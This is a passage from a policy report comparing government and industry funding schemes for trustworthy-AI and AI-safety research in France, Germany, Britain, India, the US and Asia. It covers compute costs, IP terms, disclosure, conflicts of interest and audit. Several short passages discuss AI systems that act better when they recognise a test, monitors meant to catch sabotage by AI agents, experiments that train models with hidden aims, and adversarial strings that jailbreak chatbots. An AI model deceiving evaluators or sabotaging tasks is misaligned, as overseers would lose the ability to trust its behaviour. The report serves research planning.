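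France's Confiance.ai was broader. It ran from 2021 to 2024 on about €45 million from the state and industrial partners, and developed methods and tools for trustworthy AI in industry. Its 13 founders included Airbus, Renault, Thales, Safran and the public research bodies CEA and Inria, and the group grew to about 50 partners. Companies supplied real problems, such as inspecting welds at Renault and counting gas cylinders at Air Liquide. Researchers built tools to test robustness, explain results or check data, and tried them on these problems. The programme produced a method covering the whole development process and a public catalogue of more than a hundred tools.

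Partners then set up the European Trustworthy AI Association to maintain the tools as open-source software and bring in users from other countries. The French state instead created INESIA in early 2025, a national institute that coordinates existing public bodies to evaluate AI and study its security. INESIA can examine general-purpose models, which a consortium built around factories and aircraft was not designed to do.

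| | Safeguarded AI | KI-Absicherung | Confiance.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | Programme director | Carmakers, suppliers and researchers | State and industrial partners |
| Budget | £59 million, public | About €41 million, 47% public | About €45 million, shared |
| Main user | Unsettled at first; now owners of critical software | The partners themselves | The partners themselves |
| Response to change | Cancelled two parts and replaced the goal | Kept its central problem | Extended its tools |
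| After the money | Open question | Follow-up project with similar partners | Association to maintain the tools |

The consortia's main advantage is that the people who need the result help to pay for it and are still there when the project ends. Safeguarded AI, by contrast, has to find its users while it runs. The disadvantage is that established companies choose problems they already have. Volkswagen needed a way to approve pedestrian detectors whether or not the state contributed, so an evaluator should ask how much of the partners' €22 million they would have spent anyway. The ministry's funding may still have led companies to share more with competitors. The Polish study of research consortia found this kind of additionality, but the German project had no comparison group to test for it.

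### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea do more of their AI safety work through public institutes than through missions of this kind. Japan opened an AI Safety Institute in February 2024. That same year, its National Institute of Informatics set up a centre that builds large language models openly to study their transparency and reliability. Japan's closest equivalent to a mission is the research on protecting AI systems from attack within the K Program, a ¥500 billion scheme for technologies important to economic security. Japan's Moonshot programme has ten long-term goals, including AI robots that learn and act alongside people, but none specifically for AI safety.

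South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute, and linked it to a consortium of 24 universities, companies and other bodies. The government uses a more competitive mission structure for capabilities. In August 2025 it chose five teams to build Korean foundation models, planning to cut the number of teams about every six months. A government could run a safety contest the same way, for example with teams building monitors for AI agents. The entries would be harder to judge, because safety has far fewer trustworthy tests than the dozens of public ones available for comparing foundation models.

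### The case for missions and the case against

Mariana Mazzucato, the economist most closely associated with missions, argues that governments should set the direction of innovation as well as correct market failures. Her main example in *Mission Economy* (2021) is the Apollo programme, in which NASA set a clear goal, many industries worked on it, and the work produced technologies nobody had planned. In a 2018 report for the European Commission, she says missions should be bold and socially relevant, have a measurable target and a deadline, be ambitious but realistic, involve many disciplines and sectors, and allow several competing solutions.

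Magnus Henrekson, Christian Sandström and Mikael Stenkula collected the arguments against mission programmes in *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (2024). They argue that officials don't know enough to choose the right direction, and that the companies with the most to gain will influence the choice. Agencies also have reasons to describe their own programmes as successes. Landing on the Moon was an engineering problem with a single customer, while most of today's missions concern social problems where people disagree about both the goal and the solution.

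Safeguarded AI provides evidence for both sides. Dalrymple's forecast of AI progress proved wrong within about two years, which is the knowledge problem the critics describe. Yet ARIA noticed the error, stopped before making the largest award and publicly explained why. The critics' claim that governments can't abandon a mistaken plan is too strong for an agency with limited terms, permission to underspend and a director willing to admit being wrong. The claim fits consortia better, because each partner has staff and budgets tied to the original plan. Companies had much more influence over the French and German missions than over the British one.

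The objection about goals is more serious for AI safety. Anyone could see whether astronauts had reached the Moon and returned. Safety means that certain events don't happen, which is hard to prove by a mission's deadline. If a system fails dangerously with probability *p* on each task, independently of other tasks, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 3/*p*, or 30,000, tasks without a single failure. This calculation also assumes that the tasks resemble those the system will meet in use, and that the system doesn't behave better because it recognises a test. An AI system capable of deception could violate the second assumption, and then even a million successful tests would be weak evidence of safety.

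A mission can avoid this difficulty by choosing something easier to verify, but it may then stop addressing the original problem. Safeguarded AI started as AI safety research on controlling powerful systems. Its new cybersecurity work is AI security research, which protects ordinary software from attackers who use AI. This work is worthwhile, and a red team can test it every eight weeks, but proving a firewall correct doesn't show that an AI agent with legitimate access won't misuse that access. A government that reports the whole £59 million as AI safety spending should say that it includes security work, or ministers may believe they have paid for a solution to the control problem.

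Mazzucato calls for a measurable target, and in this field the target should therefore also include an adversary who doesn't work for the builders and who gains from proving them wrong. An agency couldn't test whether it had met a goal such as "Make AI agents trustworthy by 2030". A better goal would be a monitor that catches 95% of the sabotage attempts that an independent team devises, while interrupting no more than one in a thousand ordinary tasks, on three models released after the monitor was finished. A test could show that the project had missed this goal, although meeting it would not prove that AI agents were safe. Using later models would prevent the builders from designing for a test they had already seen.

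For a goal like that, the director model is better, because new AI models will keep changing what the teams have to do. A consortium makes more sense when the users and the product are stable for several years, as with pedestrian detection, and when companies will pay about half. A director could also spend two years finding out which kind of monitor works, then hand it to a consortium of banks, hospitals or grid operators that agrees in advance to maintain it. The director should get those partners to sign before the final year begins, since the cancellation of ARIA's non-profit also meant losing the organisation that was going to maintain the code.

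## Setting the terms on compute, ownership, publication and company money

An award's conditions help determine what it is worth and who controls the results. Two teams with equal grants are in different positions if only one has to pay for its own computing or let its funder take over what it builds. Researchers and companies read these conditions before deciding whether to apply, so a funder should settle them before opening a call.

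Philanthropists can avoid much of the negotiation. According to Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026), the organisation prefers to support universities through gifts, which need only a simple letter. Its grants need an agreement signed by both sides, with clauses on governing law, intellectual property and indemnity. Governments have to account for public money, so they can't keep their terms as simple as a gift letter, but each clause they add gives a university's lawyers more to negotiate.

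### Computing and model access

The Alignment Project offered computing on top of its cash grants. Amazon Web Services (AWS) provided up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Split equally among the 60 projects, that would be up to about £83,000 each. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* also allowed researchers to spend grant money on cloud computing. They could request dedicated hardware if they needed it for security or safety reasons.

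AI Forge teams leave cloud costs out of the budget that counts towards the $1.5 million cap. GovSignals gives no ceiling for computing and asks each team for a realistic, justified estimate. Keeping cloud costs separate protects the money for salaries, but a team that pays nothing for computing has little reason to use it sparingly, so at least one reviewer must be able to judge whether 50,000 GPU hours is a sensible request. IndiaAI's stress-testing call provides no computing or hardware and requires teams to have their own working servers and laboratory staff throughout the project.

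The cost of an experiment shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a university group wants to know whether a monitor can catch AI models that hide their aims. The group downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and trains 20 versions of it to have hidden aims, using 100 million tokens (pieces of words) for each. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one version needs

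6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A data-centre GPU that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in about 29 hours. Running a trained model takes only two operations per parameter per token, but GPUs usually do this less efficiently. The group then tries ten versions of its monitor, each using a frontier model to read the records of 10,000 tasks. The table uses assumed prices of $3 per GPU hour and, for the frontier model, $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written.

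| Step | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train 20 versions of the model | 580 | $1,740 |
| Run each version on 10,000 tasks | 390 | $1,170 |
| Failed and repeated runs, at twice the work above | 1,940 | $5,820 |
| Ten monitors reading 2 billion tokens and writing 200 million | none | $15,000 |
| Total | 2,910 | $23,730 |

That is about £17,700 at the exchange rate Reuters used in October 2026. An equal share of the AWS credits would cover that amount more than four times over, but an Indian team would have to spend a fifth of a full ₹1 crore award on it. Prices change quickly, so a funder should redo the calculation with current ones.

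Training a model from scratch costs far more, but a group might need to do it to study how deception first arises. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs 20 training tokens per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 400,000 GPU hours and cost $1.2 million. A model a tenth of the size would also need only a tenth of the tokens, so it would cost a hundredth as much, about $12,000. Academic funders can therefore afford many experiments on small models but very few on large ones.

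Credits also don't give researchers access to everything they may need to study. A researcher using a company's paid interface can send a model questions but usually can't inspect its internal workings. Credits are enough for one challenge on DARPA's first AI Forge list, which is to trace failures in long tasks without seeing inside the model. Another challenge on the list is to find which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and a team needs either an open-weight model or special permission from a developer to do that.

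A funder should get companies to state which models they will provide, whether researchers may inspect or retrain them, and how long each version will remain available. If a company withdraws a model partway through a project, researchers can't repeat the experiments that used it. The offer should also be in GPU hours or tokens, because credits in pounds buy less if the company raises its prices.

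### Public computing schemes

Researchers whose grants don't include computing can apply for time on public machines. In Britain they can use the AI Research Resource, a group of national supercomputers. UKRI offers a rapid access route that provides computing time but no money. Its Gateway route is open to ideas from across the programme's remit, so safety researchers compete with applicants from other fields.

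On the Gateway route, UKRI also caps the value of the computing a company can receive as a share of the project's total cost. For experimental development, the cap is 45% for a small company and 25% for a large one. A small company with a £100,000 project can receive computing worth £45,000 and has to find the other £55,000. For work further from the market, the caps rise to 70% and 50%. A small company that wanted £80,000 of computing and £20,000 of staff time to test a model would exceed even the 70% cap, and automated safety testing can easily have costs like these.

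Other users want a lot of compute. In three months, more than 200 start-ups asked for over 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The average request was about 335,000 hours, enough to run 38 GPUs continuously for a year. The deception experiment above would need less than 1% of that. If the government reserved 300,000 hours a year for safety research, which is less than the average start-up request, it could support about 100 such experiments.

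The UK government says it offered its new Fundamental AI Research Lab up to £40 million over six years, plus access to public computing through the AI Research Resource worth tens of millions of pounds. IndiaAI could similarly give every team that wins a safety award automatic access to the mission's subsidised GPUs.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in 2024. The pilot combines public computers with computing and model credits donated by companies, and its first call for proposals favoured research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The European Union opens its publicly funded AI supercomputers to researchers and small companies, but doesn't reserve them for safety research.

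### Who owns the results

The three schemes also give researchers very different rights over what they make.

| | Alignment Project | AI Forge | Indian stress-testing call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the result without paying | The funder and anyone it sublicenses | Anyone | Indian government bodies, for non-commercial purposes |
| Who can sell products based on it | The owner and possibly the funder's licensees | Anyone | The owner, and others by agreement |
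| Can the funder take ownership? | Not in the published terms | Not in the published terms | Yes, without compensation |

GovSignals encourages AI Forge teams to release their work under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell software. Teams may use an equally permissive licence if the government approves. DARPA's June request for information had given the MIT licence as an example. Apache 2.0 is similar but also expressly licenses the contributors' patents, so a university can't give away a program and later charge its users for a patent on the method inside it.

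Open licences suit basic research, as well as prototypes that many organisations need to inspect. But a team can release new code that depends on an older, private component. AI Forge requires teams to disclose such background IP, so the government knows about the dependency, but disclosure does not remove it. A simple test is whether an outsider can install and run the result using only the parts the team has released.

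The Indian rules suit product development better in one respect, because the recipient owns the result, can sell it and may keep the earnings for further research. But IndiaAI gives government bodies, including state-owned companies, the right to a free licence for non-commercial use. If public agencies are the main users of a stress-testing tool, the firm that built it may have almost nobody left to charge. The government could avoid this by keeping its free licence only for the version it paid for and buying updates and support at a normal price.

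The takeover clause is a bigger problem. IndiaAI can take the intellectual property "in the interest of Indian sovereignty" without paying the recipient. IndiaAI doesn't define the phrase, and either its own chief executive or the ministry's top official makes the final decision in a dispute. The ministry can also change the grant conditions later. If investors value a product at ₹10 crore and see a 5% chance of takeover, the clause reduces its expected value by ₹50 lakh, half of the largest possible award.

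A government may have good reason to intervene if, for example, a firm that tests the government's critical systems is about to sell its testing tool to a hostile buyer. In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 addresses a similar problem. If the owner of a publicly funded invention fails to develop it, or if health or safety needs require action, an agency can make the owner license it to someone else on reasonable terms. The owner keeps the patent and can appeal. India could limit its own powers in a similar way by listing the events that allow a takeover and having an independent valuer set the price.

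The UK AI Security Institute's terms for the Alignment Project let recipients keep ownership but give the project a free, worldwide licence that it can sublicense to others. These terms work well for alignment theory but could worry a start-up, because the project's backers include companies that might compete with the start-up. A funder using this clause should state who may receive a sublicence.

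Mission programmes need a mixture of these terms. Their directors must be able to combine different teams' work, so all teams should openly license the software and data formats that connect it. Otherwise one partner could leave with a component that everyone else needs. Companies can keep exclusive rights to the separate products they build on top.

### Patents and dangerous findings

Patents can delay publication because in most countries publicly describing an invention can destroy the right to patent it. Under IndiaAI's terms, researchers who want to protect their results must arrange the legal protection before publishing them. A university can usually file a first application within weeks, and the American NIH has long considered a delay of 30 to 60 days reasonable. IndiaAI's terms set no limit, so a cautious legal office could hold up a paper until companies had replaced the models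 it studied. Much of this work would also be hard to patent, since Indian law excludes computer programs as such.

AI Forge projects must count as fundamental research, which DARPA says should stay free of publication restrictions under American defence policy. But DARPA's June request also asked universities whether they could do classified work, so later projects may have tighter limits. The UK AI Security Institute sets publication limits case by case, depending on the funder, and told applicants to ask about them if they expected to publish. A doctoral student who needs papers for a thesis should get the limits in writing before joining a project.

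Some findings can help attackers. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, showed how a program could write strings of text that made chatbots comply with harmful requests. The strings worked on several companies' models, including some whose internals the researchers couldn't see. The researchers told the companies before publishing the paper and the code.

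Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker 90 days to repair them before publishing. This works less well for AI models, because the developer may not know how to remove the weakness. A delay still gives the developer time to add monitoring, but an indefinite delay would leave customers trusting a model that the researchers know is unsafe.

For AI research, a funder could set a default delay of 90 days, after which the team would publish its findings without anything that works as a ready-made attack. The team or the developer could request a longer delay from a panel of security specialists with no ties to the developer, and any extension would expire unless the panel renewed it. The panel should ask how much publication would add to what attackers can already do. Keeping a well-known technique secret mostly hurts defenders, but a working method for making a pathogen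 more dangerous might never be safe to publish.

### Limits on foreign researchers

Only American citizens and permanent residents can be lead or co-lead researchers on an AI Forge project. Someone on a temporary work visa can be the technical lead, but only a lead or co-lead may present at Pitch Day, so a colleague might have to present a method that the visa holder invented. GovSignals also requires every foreign participant, including permanent residents, to complete extra forms and provide two identity documents. The government must approve these participants before they can take part in the pitch.

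These rules affect a large part of the American research workforce. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), from the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth who worked in the United States, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many of the 63% who took their first degree abroad will have become permanent residents or citizens, so the rules exclude far fewer than 63% of these researchers. They most affect young academics, who may wait years for permanent residence and are often the ones who know the newest methods.

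Governments have good reasons for some restrictions. A researcher on a defence project may learn which military systems are weak, or get access to models that a foreign intelligence service would like to steal. But AI Forge teams do fundamental research and are expected to release their results publicly. DARPA says it also runs a security review of the senior and key people on all its grants and cooperative agreements. A blanket rule adds most to individual review when leaders receive sensitive information that will not be published, and least when they work on open-weight models and public data.

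Suspicion can also discourage people whom no rule excludes. In 2018, the NIH began investigating scientists' foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) found that American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China then became less productive than similar scientists whose foreign colleagues were elsewhere.

Besides the 51% shareholding rule for companies, India requires researchers to get IndiaAI's permission before they collaborate with any foreign person, university or company on a funded project. That requirement is reasonable for a tool that will probe government networks, but less so for a public test of how chatbots handle mixed Hindi and English. If approval takes two months, the team loses a sixth of a one-year award. IndiaAI could approve collaboration on public data in advance and keep individual checks for sensitive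 systems.

The Alignment Project accepted applicants of any nationality, subject to financial and legal checks. But each grant agreement is with the lead researcher's university, and it ends if the researcher moves to another. Early-career academics move often, so a funder that wants to keep them in the field should let the grant move with them.

### Company money in British schemes

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the first round and enough to fund about 12 of the 60 projects at the average award. AWS provided the cloud credits. Microsoft and Anthropic also supported the fund, but the UK government did not give separate amounts for them when it announced the awards. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence selection and only increased the number of already vetted projects that could go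 ahead. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps administer the grant.

The timing makes this claim more believable. OpenAI announced its grant after experts had reviewed the proposals, so applicants couldn't have written them to please OpenAI. But the fund's rules let individual funders add their own scoring, and applicants had known since July 2025 that Anthropic and AWS were among the backers.

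Some of the fund's advisers also have links to AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute lists Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind as an adviser. It also lists Zico Kolter as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, but doesn't mention that he joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The advisers guide the fund's direction, while separate panels assess applications, so these links don't show that anyone favoured a company. Given such links, a fund should still publish its advisers' outside positions as well as their university posts.

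The same question arises at the Fundamental AI Research Lab, where Raia Hadsell, a vice-president of Google DeepMind, chairs the panel that assesses proposals. She knows the science better than almost any official could, but the lab may work on methods that compete with her company's. A government could get the same expertise by having a company scientist advise the panel rather than chair it.

Corporate support is much larger at the AI Biosecurity Lab, where OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits and other help, compared with £100 million from the government. None of the companies' share is cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI will give the lab access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme, according to the Cabinet Office. Google DeepMind's scientists will join the lab's research,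 and the company will also "look to provide" access to Gemini and specialised science models, which is weaker than a promise. Basecamp Research, a British company, will offer its AI models for biology and its technical expertise.

The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments. Access to the best models could save a lot of time on this work. The lab's main job is not to inspect its donors, so it has less of a conflict of interest than a testing body would. But two-thirds of its announced resources would tie it to two suppliers. If its engineers build a detection system around one company's model, then once the credits run out, the lab will have to pay whatever that company charges or rebuild the system. Its scientists may also hesitate to report that a donor's model makes it easier to create a pathogen.

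The lab can reduce the first risk by testing its important tools on a second company's model every year. To reduce the second, ministers could have a body that doesn't depend on the donors' credits, such as AISI, judge the donors' models. When the government launched the lab, it had not announced the members of the lab's scientific advisory committee, so it could still require them to declare any income or shares from the donors.

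### Whether company funding changes research

Company funding could affect which questions researchers ask, what they find, or whether they publish. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from fields other than AI.

*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies, mostly from medicine, nutrition and similar fields. It found that companies tended to fund research on products and activities they could sell, which can draw attention away from questions that matter more to public health. A company can have this effect by funding more of the research it likes, without interfering in any project.

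Evidence from medical research suggests that company money also affects findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined studies of drug and medical device research. Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Differences in standard measures of research quality did not explain the gap, so a funder couldn't rely on ordinary peer review to catch the problem.

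The best causal evidence concerns the balance between public and private money. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina, He and colleagues followed researchers at 22 American universities whose fields suddenly lost federal funding. The researchers replaced some of it with private funding. They then published less and patented more, and companies more often controlled the results. The papers they no longer published tended to be more basic and of higher quality. Losing public money, rather than gaining private money, may explain some of the change, but the study suggests that a government can't replace its own grants with company money and expect the same research.

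Evidence from AI is more limited. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities and concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) found that, of the computer science faculty at four leading universities whose funding could be identified, more than half had received money from large technology companies. Neither study tests whether company money leads AI safety researchers to conclusions more favourable to the companies.

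Drug trials are a much better comparison for a study of whether a sponsor's model is safe to release than for a grant on game theory, where no result would help or hurt a particular product. The main danger with the theory grant is that company money gradually determines which theories universities pursue. OpenAI gives a reason to think its own grant is different, since it wants outside teams to explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans.

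Critics also doubt that the money shows much commitment. DIGIT, a technology news site, called the fund's £27 million a "rounding error" compared with spending on AI development, and noted that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. OpenAI's contribution was less than a thousandth of 1% of that valuation. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) raised questions in its headline about digital sovereignty, meaning how far Britain should depend on foreign technology companies. Both complaints are stronger arguments against relying on the money than against accepting it.

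### How to accept company support safely

Companies can argue strongly, in reply to the worry about their influence, that some research is impossible without them. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. A government that refused all corporate help would fund research on older or smaller systems, and might learn little about the models that millions of people use. Governments should therefore accept access more readily than money, and attach conditions to both.

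Companies should pay into a common pool, and independent experts should rank the proposals before any company learns what they contain. If a company wants to support only one topic, such as interpretability, the funder can accept that restriction but should publish it and use public money to cover the topics that no company chose.

Funders should also publish who contributed money, credits or staff time to each project. Readers can't tell from a total for the whole fund whether the company that supplied £80,000 of model credits also makes the model praised in a paper.

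Having several donors helps only if their interests differ. The Alignment Project has 16 backers, but its four large technology backers are less independent of each other than they look, because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and Amazon is one in Anthropic. A fund can check its dependence on donors by asking what would happen if one group of connected companies left. Without OpenAI's £5.6 million, the Alignment Project would still have had £21.4 million. The AI Biosecurity Lab would lose up to a third of its announced resources if either of its two main donors left.

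Access to models needs the firmest guarantee, because a company can punish criticism by switching off an account. The agreement should require the company to keep named models available until the project ends, even if the researchers publish something damaging. The company could see a draft 30 days before publication to point out errors and security risks, but it couldn't stop or edit the paper. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) makes the related proposal that companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Without such a promise, a team paid by the government to find a model's weaknesses could breach the company's terms of service by doing that work.

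## Monitoring, auditing and measuring results

Once an award has started, its funder needs to know whether the team spent the money as agreed, whether it did the promised work, and whether that work made AI safer. Each question needs a separate answer, though officials often treat an answer to one as an answer to the others. A university can account for every pound of a project that produced nothing useful, and a team can deliver every report and tool on time without changing how anyone builds or uses AI.

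### What each tier can show

| | Was the money spent as agreed? | Was the promised work done? | Did it make AI safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Yes, from the accounts | Mostly, from reports and papers, though good researchers change their plans | Rarely, and only years later |
| Collaborative prototyping | Yes, but across several partners' accounts | Yes, from the trial | Only in the setting of the trial |
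| Product development | Yes; under a fixed-price contract the buyer hardly needs to ask | Yes, from the acceptance test | In part, if the buyer recorded failures before and after |
| Mission programme | Yes | Yes for each project; for the goal, only if someone can test it | Only if the goal itself measures safety |

The last column is the hardest to fill in because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a company's chatbot gives less dangerous advice in the year after it adopts a publicly funded tool, the improvement may be due to a better model the company switched to that year.

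### Following a project while it runs

Most funders start with progress reports. The UK AI Security Institute expects regular meetings and updates against financial and non-financial measures for its Challenge Fund. The most useful report is a page or two on what the team has learned, what it tried that failed, which dates have moved and what it will now do differently.

Frequent reports are expensive. If each of the 60 Alignment Project teams spends one day a month on its report and payment claim, that adds up to 720 days a year, worth £216,000 at £300 a day. An official who spends two hours on each report needs 120 hours a month, most of a full-time job. Quarterly reports would cut the work for teams and officials by two-thirds, but a project could then go wrong for three months before anyone outside it knew.

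Milestone payments give the funder some power to act on a bad report. They work when an outsider can check the milestone, as with "run the monitor on 5,000 of the partner's real tasks". If a lot of money depends on each milestone, though, teams will propose easy ones.

Site visits reveal what teams leave out of reports. The visitor should talk to the junior researchers and the intended user as well as the project's leader, and ask someone to run the software during the visit. A funder with 60 projects could visit the ten largest and five others chosen at random, so that every team knows a visit is possible.

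The best evidence about a prototype or product comes from a technical test by an outside team. According to GovSignals, AI Forge projects end in a demonstration to the Governing Council. The council also picks the winners, so it will be judging its own choices, and teams can usually choose to demonstrate tasks that their systems handle well. An independent laboratory could receive the software two weeks before the demonstration and test it on tasks the laboratory chooses. Setting aside 3% of a $1.5 million award would provide $45,000 for this.

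Financial auditors usually check the accounts after the work is over. A final evaluation should come later, once other people have had time to use the results.

### How India controls spending

India's call for stress-testing tools is an example of close financial monitoring. IndiaAI requires each winner to keep a separate audited account for the project and to report at least every six months on progress and on spending under each approved heading. Every year the winner must also send an audited statement and a utilisation certificate, which formally declares how it used the grant. It must return unspent money with any interest earned and open its books to IndiaAI on reasonable notice. IndiaAI owns any lasting equipment bought mainly with the grant, and winners must send a list of it before they receive another instalment.

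These rules make it hard to spend a safety grant on something else, but they are slow for a one-year award. India's financial year ends on 31 March, and the audited statement is due within six months. If a project ran from October 2026 to September 2027, the first audited statement could arrive as late as the project's last day, and the second a year later. The progress report comes sooner, but a team that submits it at the deadline will already be halfway through the project.

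IndiaAI asks much less about whether anyone uses the results. Winners must report patents and other intellectual property every year until five years after the project closes, and must disclose any licence or sale within six weeks. IndiaAI would therefore learn of a commercial deal, but not that a welfare office tried the free version and gave up on it. It also scores proposals on whether applicants define measures of impact, so each team picks its own measures and the results will be hard to compare. The annual return could also ask who used the tool last month and for what, which would add very little work.

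### ARIA and freedom of information

ARIA relies more on its programme directors' judgement. Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that directors rate projects red, amber or green (*Oral evidence*, 2025). He said ARIA celebrates red ratings because they show that a director is learning. The government approved a single business case for the whole agency, so ARIA draws cash as needed without justifying each programme to the Treasury.

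Parliament also left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act. The Act lets anyone ask a public body for information it holds and complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, if the body refuses. It covers AISI, which is part of a government department, but AISI can withhold information on national security grounds.

Ministers defend the exemption on practical grounds. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark said that ARIA is small, has limited capacity to handle requests and is already subject to other legal transparency duties. Matt Clifford, then ARIA's chair, told MPs that the agency publishes a lot voluntarily, and that it would be worse to have ARIA under the Act but less open. ARIA invites public comments on its programme plans before launching them. It published proposals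 and contracts from its disputed climate-cooling programme, and ARIA (2026) lists most contracts and grants of £25,000 or more that it expects to award in the next three months. Directors might also write less frankly about a weak project if journalists could request the file.

Critics of ARIA's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act reply that the law already deals with these problems. mySociety's *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening* (2022) says that the Act protects particular kinds of information and that very few public organisations are excluded entirely. The campaigning newsletter Democracy for Sale notes that DARPA, the model for ARIA, is subject to the equivalent American law. The News Media Association's *Peers Voice Accountability Concerns Over ARIA FOI Exemption* reports that Viscount Stansgate, a Labour peer, told the House of Lords that the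 Information Commissioner's Office strongly favoured bringing ARIA under the Act.

The workload argument for exempting ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act is weak. Most public bodies can refuse a request if finding the information would take more than 18 hours. Ten requests a month at that limit would take 180 hours, slightly more than one full-time job. In March 2026 ARIA had 86 staff and £514 million in active research agreements, so it could afford one more person. The argument about frankness is stronger, but the Act already lets public bodies withhold frank internal advice when disclosure would do more harm than good.

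One case has already tested how ARIA would cope with such a law. Democracy for Sale asked who had received money under ARIA's Scoping Our Planet theme, using separate rules on environmental information that do cover ARIA. ARIA replied that this was not environmental information. The Information Commissioner disagreed, and ARIA then released nearly everything, including how it had allocated about £5 million. The final decision, ICO (2025), upheld the complaint about ARIA's delay but allowed it to withhold a small, commercially sensitive part. ARIA now answers requests for environmental information and tells people how to appeal. But these rules are little help to anyone asking about Safeguarded AI, because few of its records concern the environment.

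### What British auditors and committees have examined

ARIA's exemption doesn't affect its audit. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office (NAO), gave ARIA's 2025–26 accounts a clean opinion and confirmed that the money was spent for the purposes Parliament intended. ARIA reported no confirmed fraud and £20,492 in "fruitless payments", meaning money spent for no benefit. Its internal auditors gave its controls for monitoring programmes the best of four ratings.

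In the same annual report, however, ARIA named "portfolio management too passive" as a new top strategic risk. The good rating does not rule out this risk, because an auditor can confirm that directors hold their quarterly reviews without knowing whether those directors stop the right projects. In response, ARIA now also reviews each programme annually.

None of these auditors judged whether ARIA's AI research was worth its cost. The National Audit Office's *Science and innovation* page lists a March 2026 value-for-money report on research infrastructure and a study, due in summer 2027, of how ready regulators are for AI risk. It lists no recent study of ARIA or AISI. The NAO has examined UKRI, the much larger public research funder, and recommended better data for decisions, a culture that supports well-managed risks and a clearer definition of what the spending should achieve, according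 to The Independent. All three recommendations would suit an AI safety scheme.

Parliamentary committees have asked about conflicts of interest, which an audit of past spending can miss. At the 2025 hearing, the MP Kit Malthouse asked what would stop a programme director from leaving to join an organisation they had funded. Gur said that ARIA was still writing its policy on departures. A year later, Clifford took a senior job at Anthropic and planned to remain ARIA's chair. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, told the government that this created "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford resigned three days later, as Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported.

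Committees can act quickly, but members ask about whatever concerns them at the time. The day after the resignation, peers questioned Gur's successor, Kathleen Fisher. Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) describes an exchange about whether ARIA's American partners would take British inventions abroad. That is a fair question about economic benefit, but it has little to do with whether the research works. Neither the 2025 hearing nor Onwurah's letter assessed AISI's grants.

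### What funders can count

Every measure of output loses value once people are rewarded for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

| Measure | How people can game it | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Split one result into three papers, or credit one paper to several grants | Ask for the team's best result and have outsiders read it |
| Tools released | Post code that nobody maintains | Ask a stranger to install and run it |
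| Adoption by developers | Count downloads, or get a letter from a friendly company | Ask what the developer would do if the tool disappeared |
| People trained | Count everyone who attended a workshop | Find out where they work two years later |
| Standards changed | Claim credit for one comment among hundreds | Compare the drafts before and after the team's proposal |
| Scores on safety tests | Choose tests on which any more capable model does better | Compare models of similar capability |

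In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks rose with their general capabilities. A team could therefore report higher safety scores each year simply by testing newer models.

It is easier to count activities than to find evidence that they changed anything. According to ARIA's annual report, one of its partners held 30 gatherings with more than 5,000 attendees in under a year. Those figures show interest in the events, but not how many attendees started a project or changed what they were working on.

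Clifford proposed a stricter test to MPs, under which a piece of work has failed if nobody else wants to take it over after three to five years. This is a poor rule for safety research that governments fund because no company will pay for it, though it is sensible for a battery or a medical device.

Suppose two projects each receive £450,000 and publish four papers. One is a mathematical study of how people could supervise more capable AI systems. The other produces a tool that a developer now uses to monitor AI agents. A funder that counts papers will rate them equally, though the second has had a practical effect.

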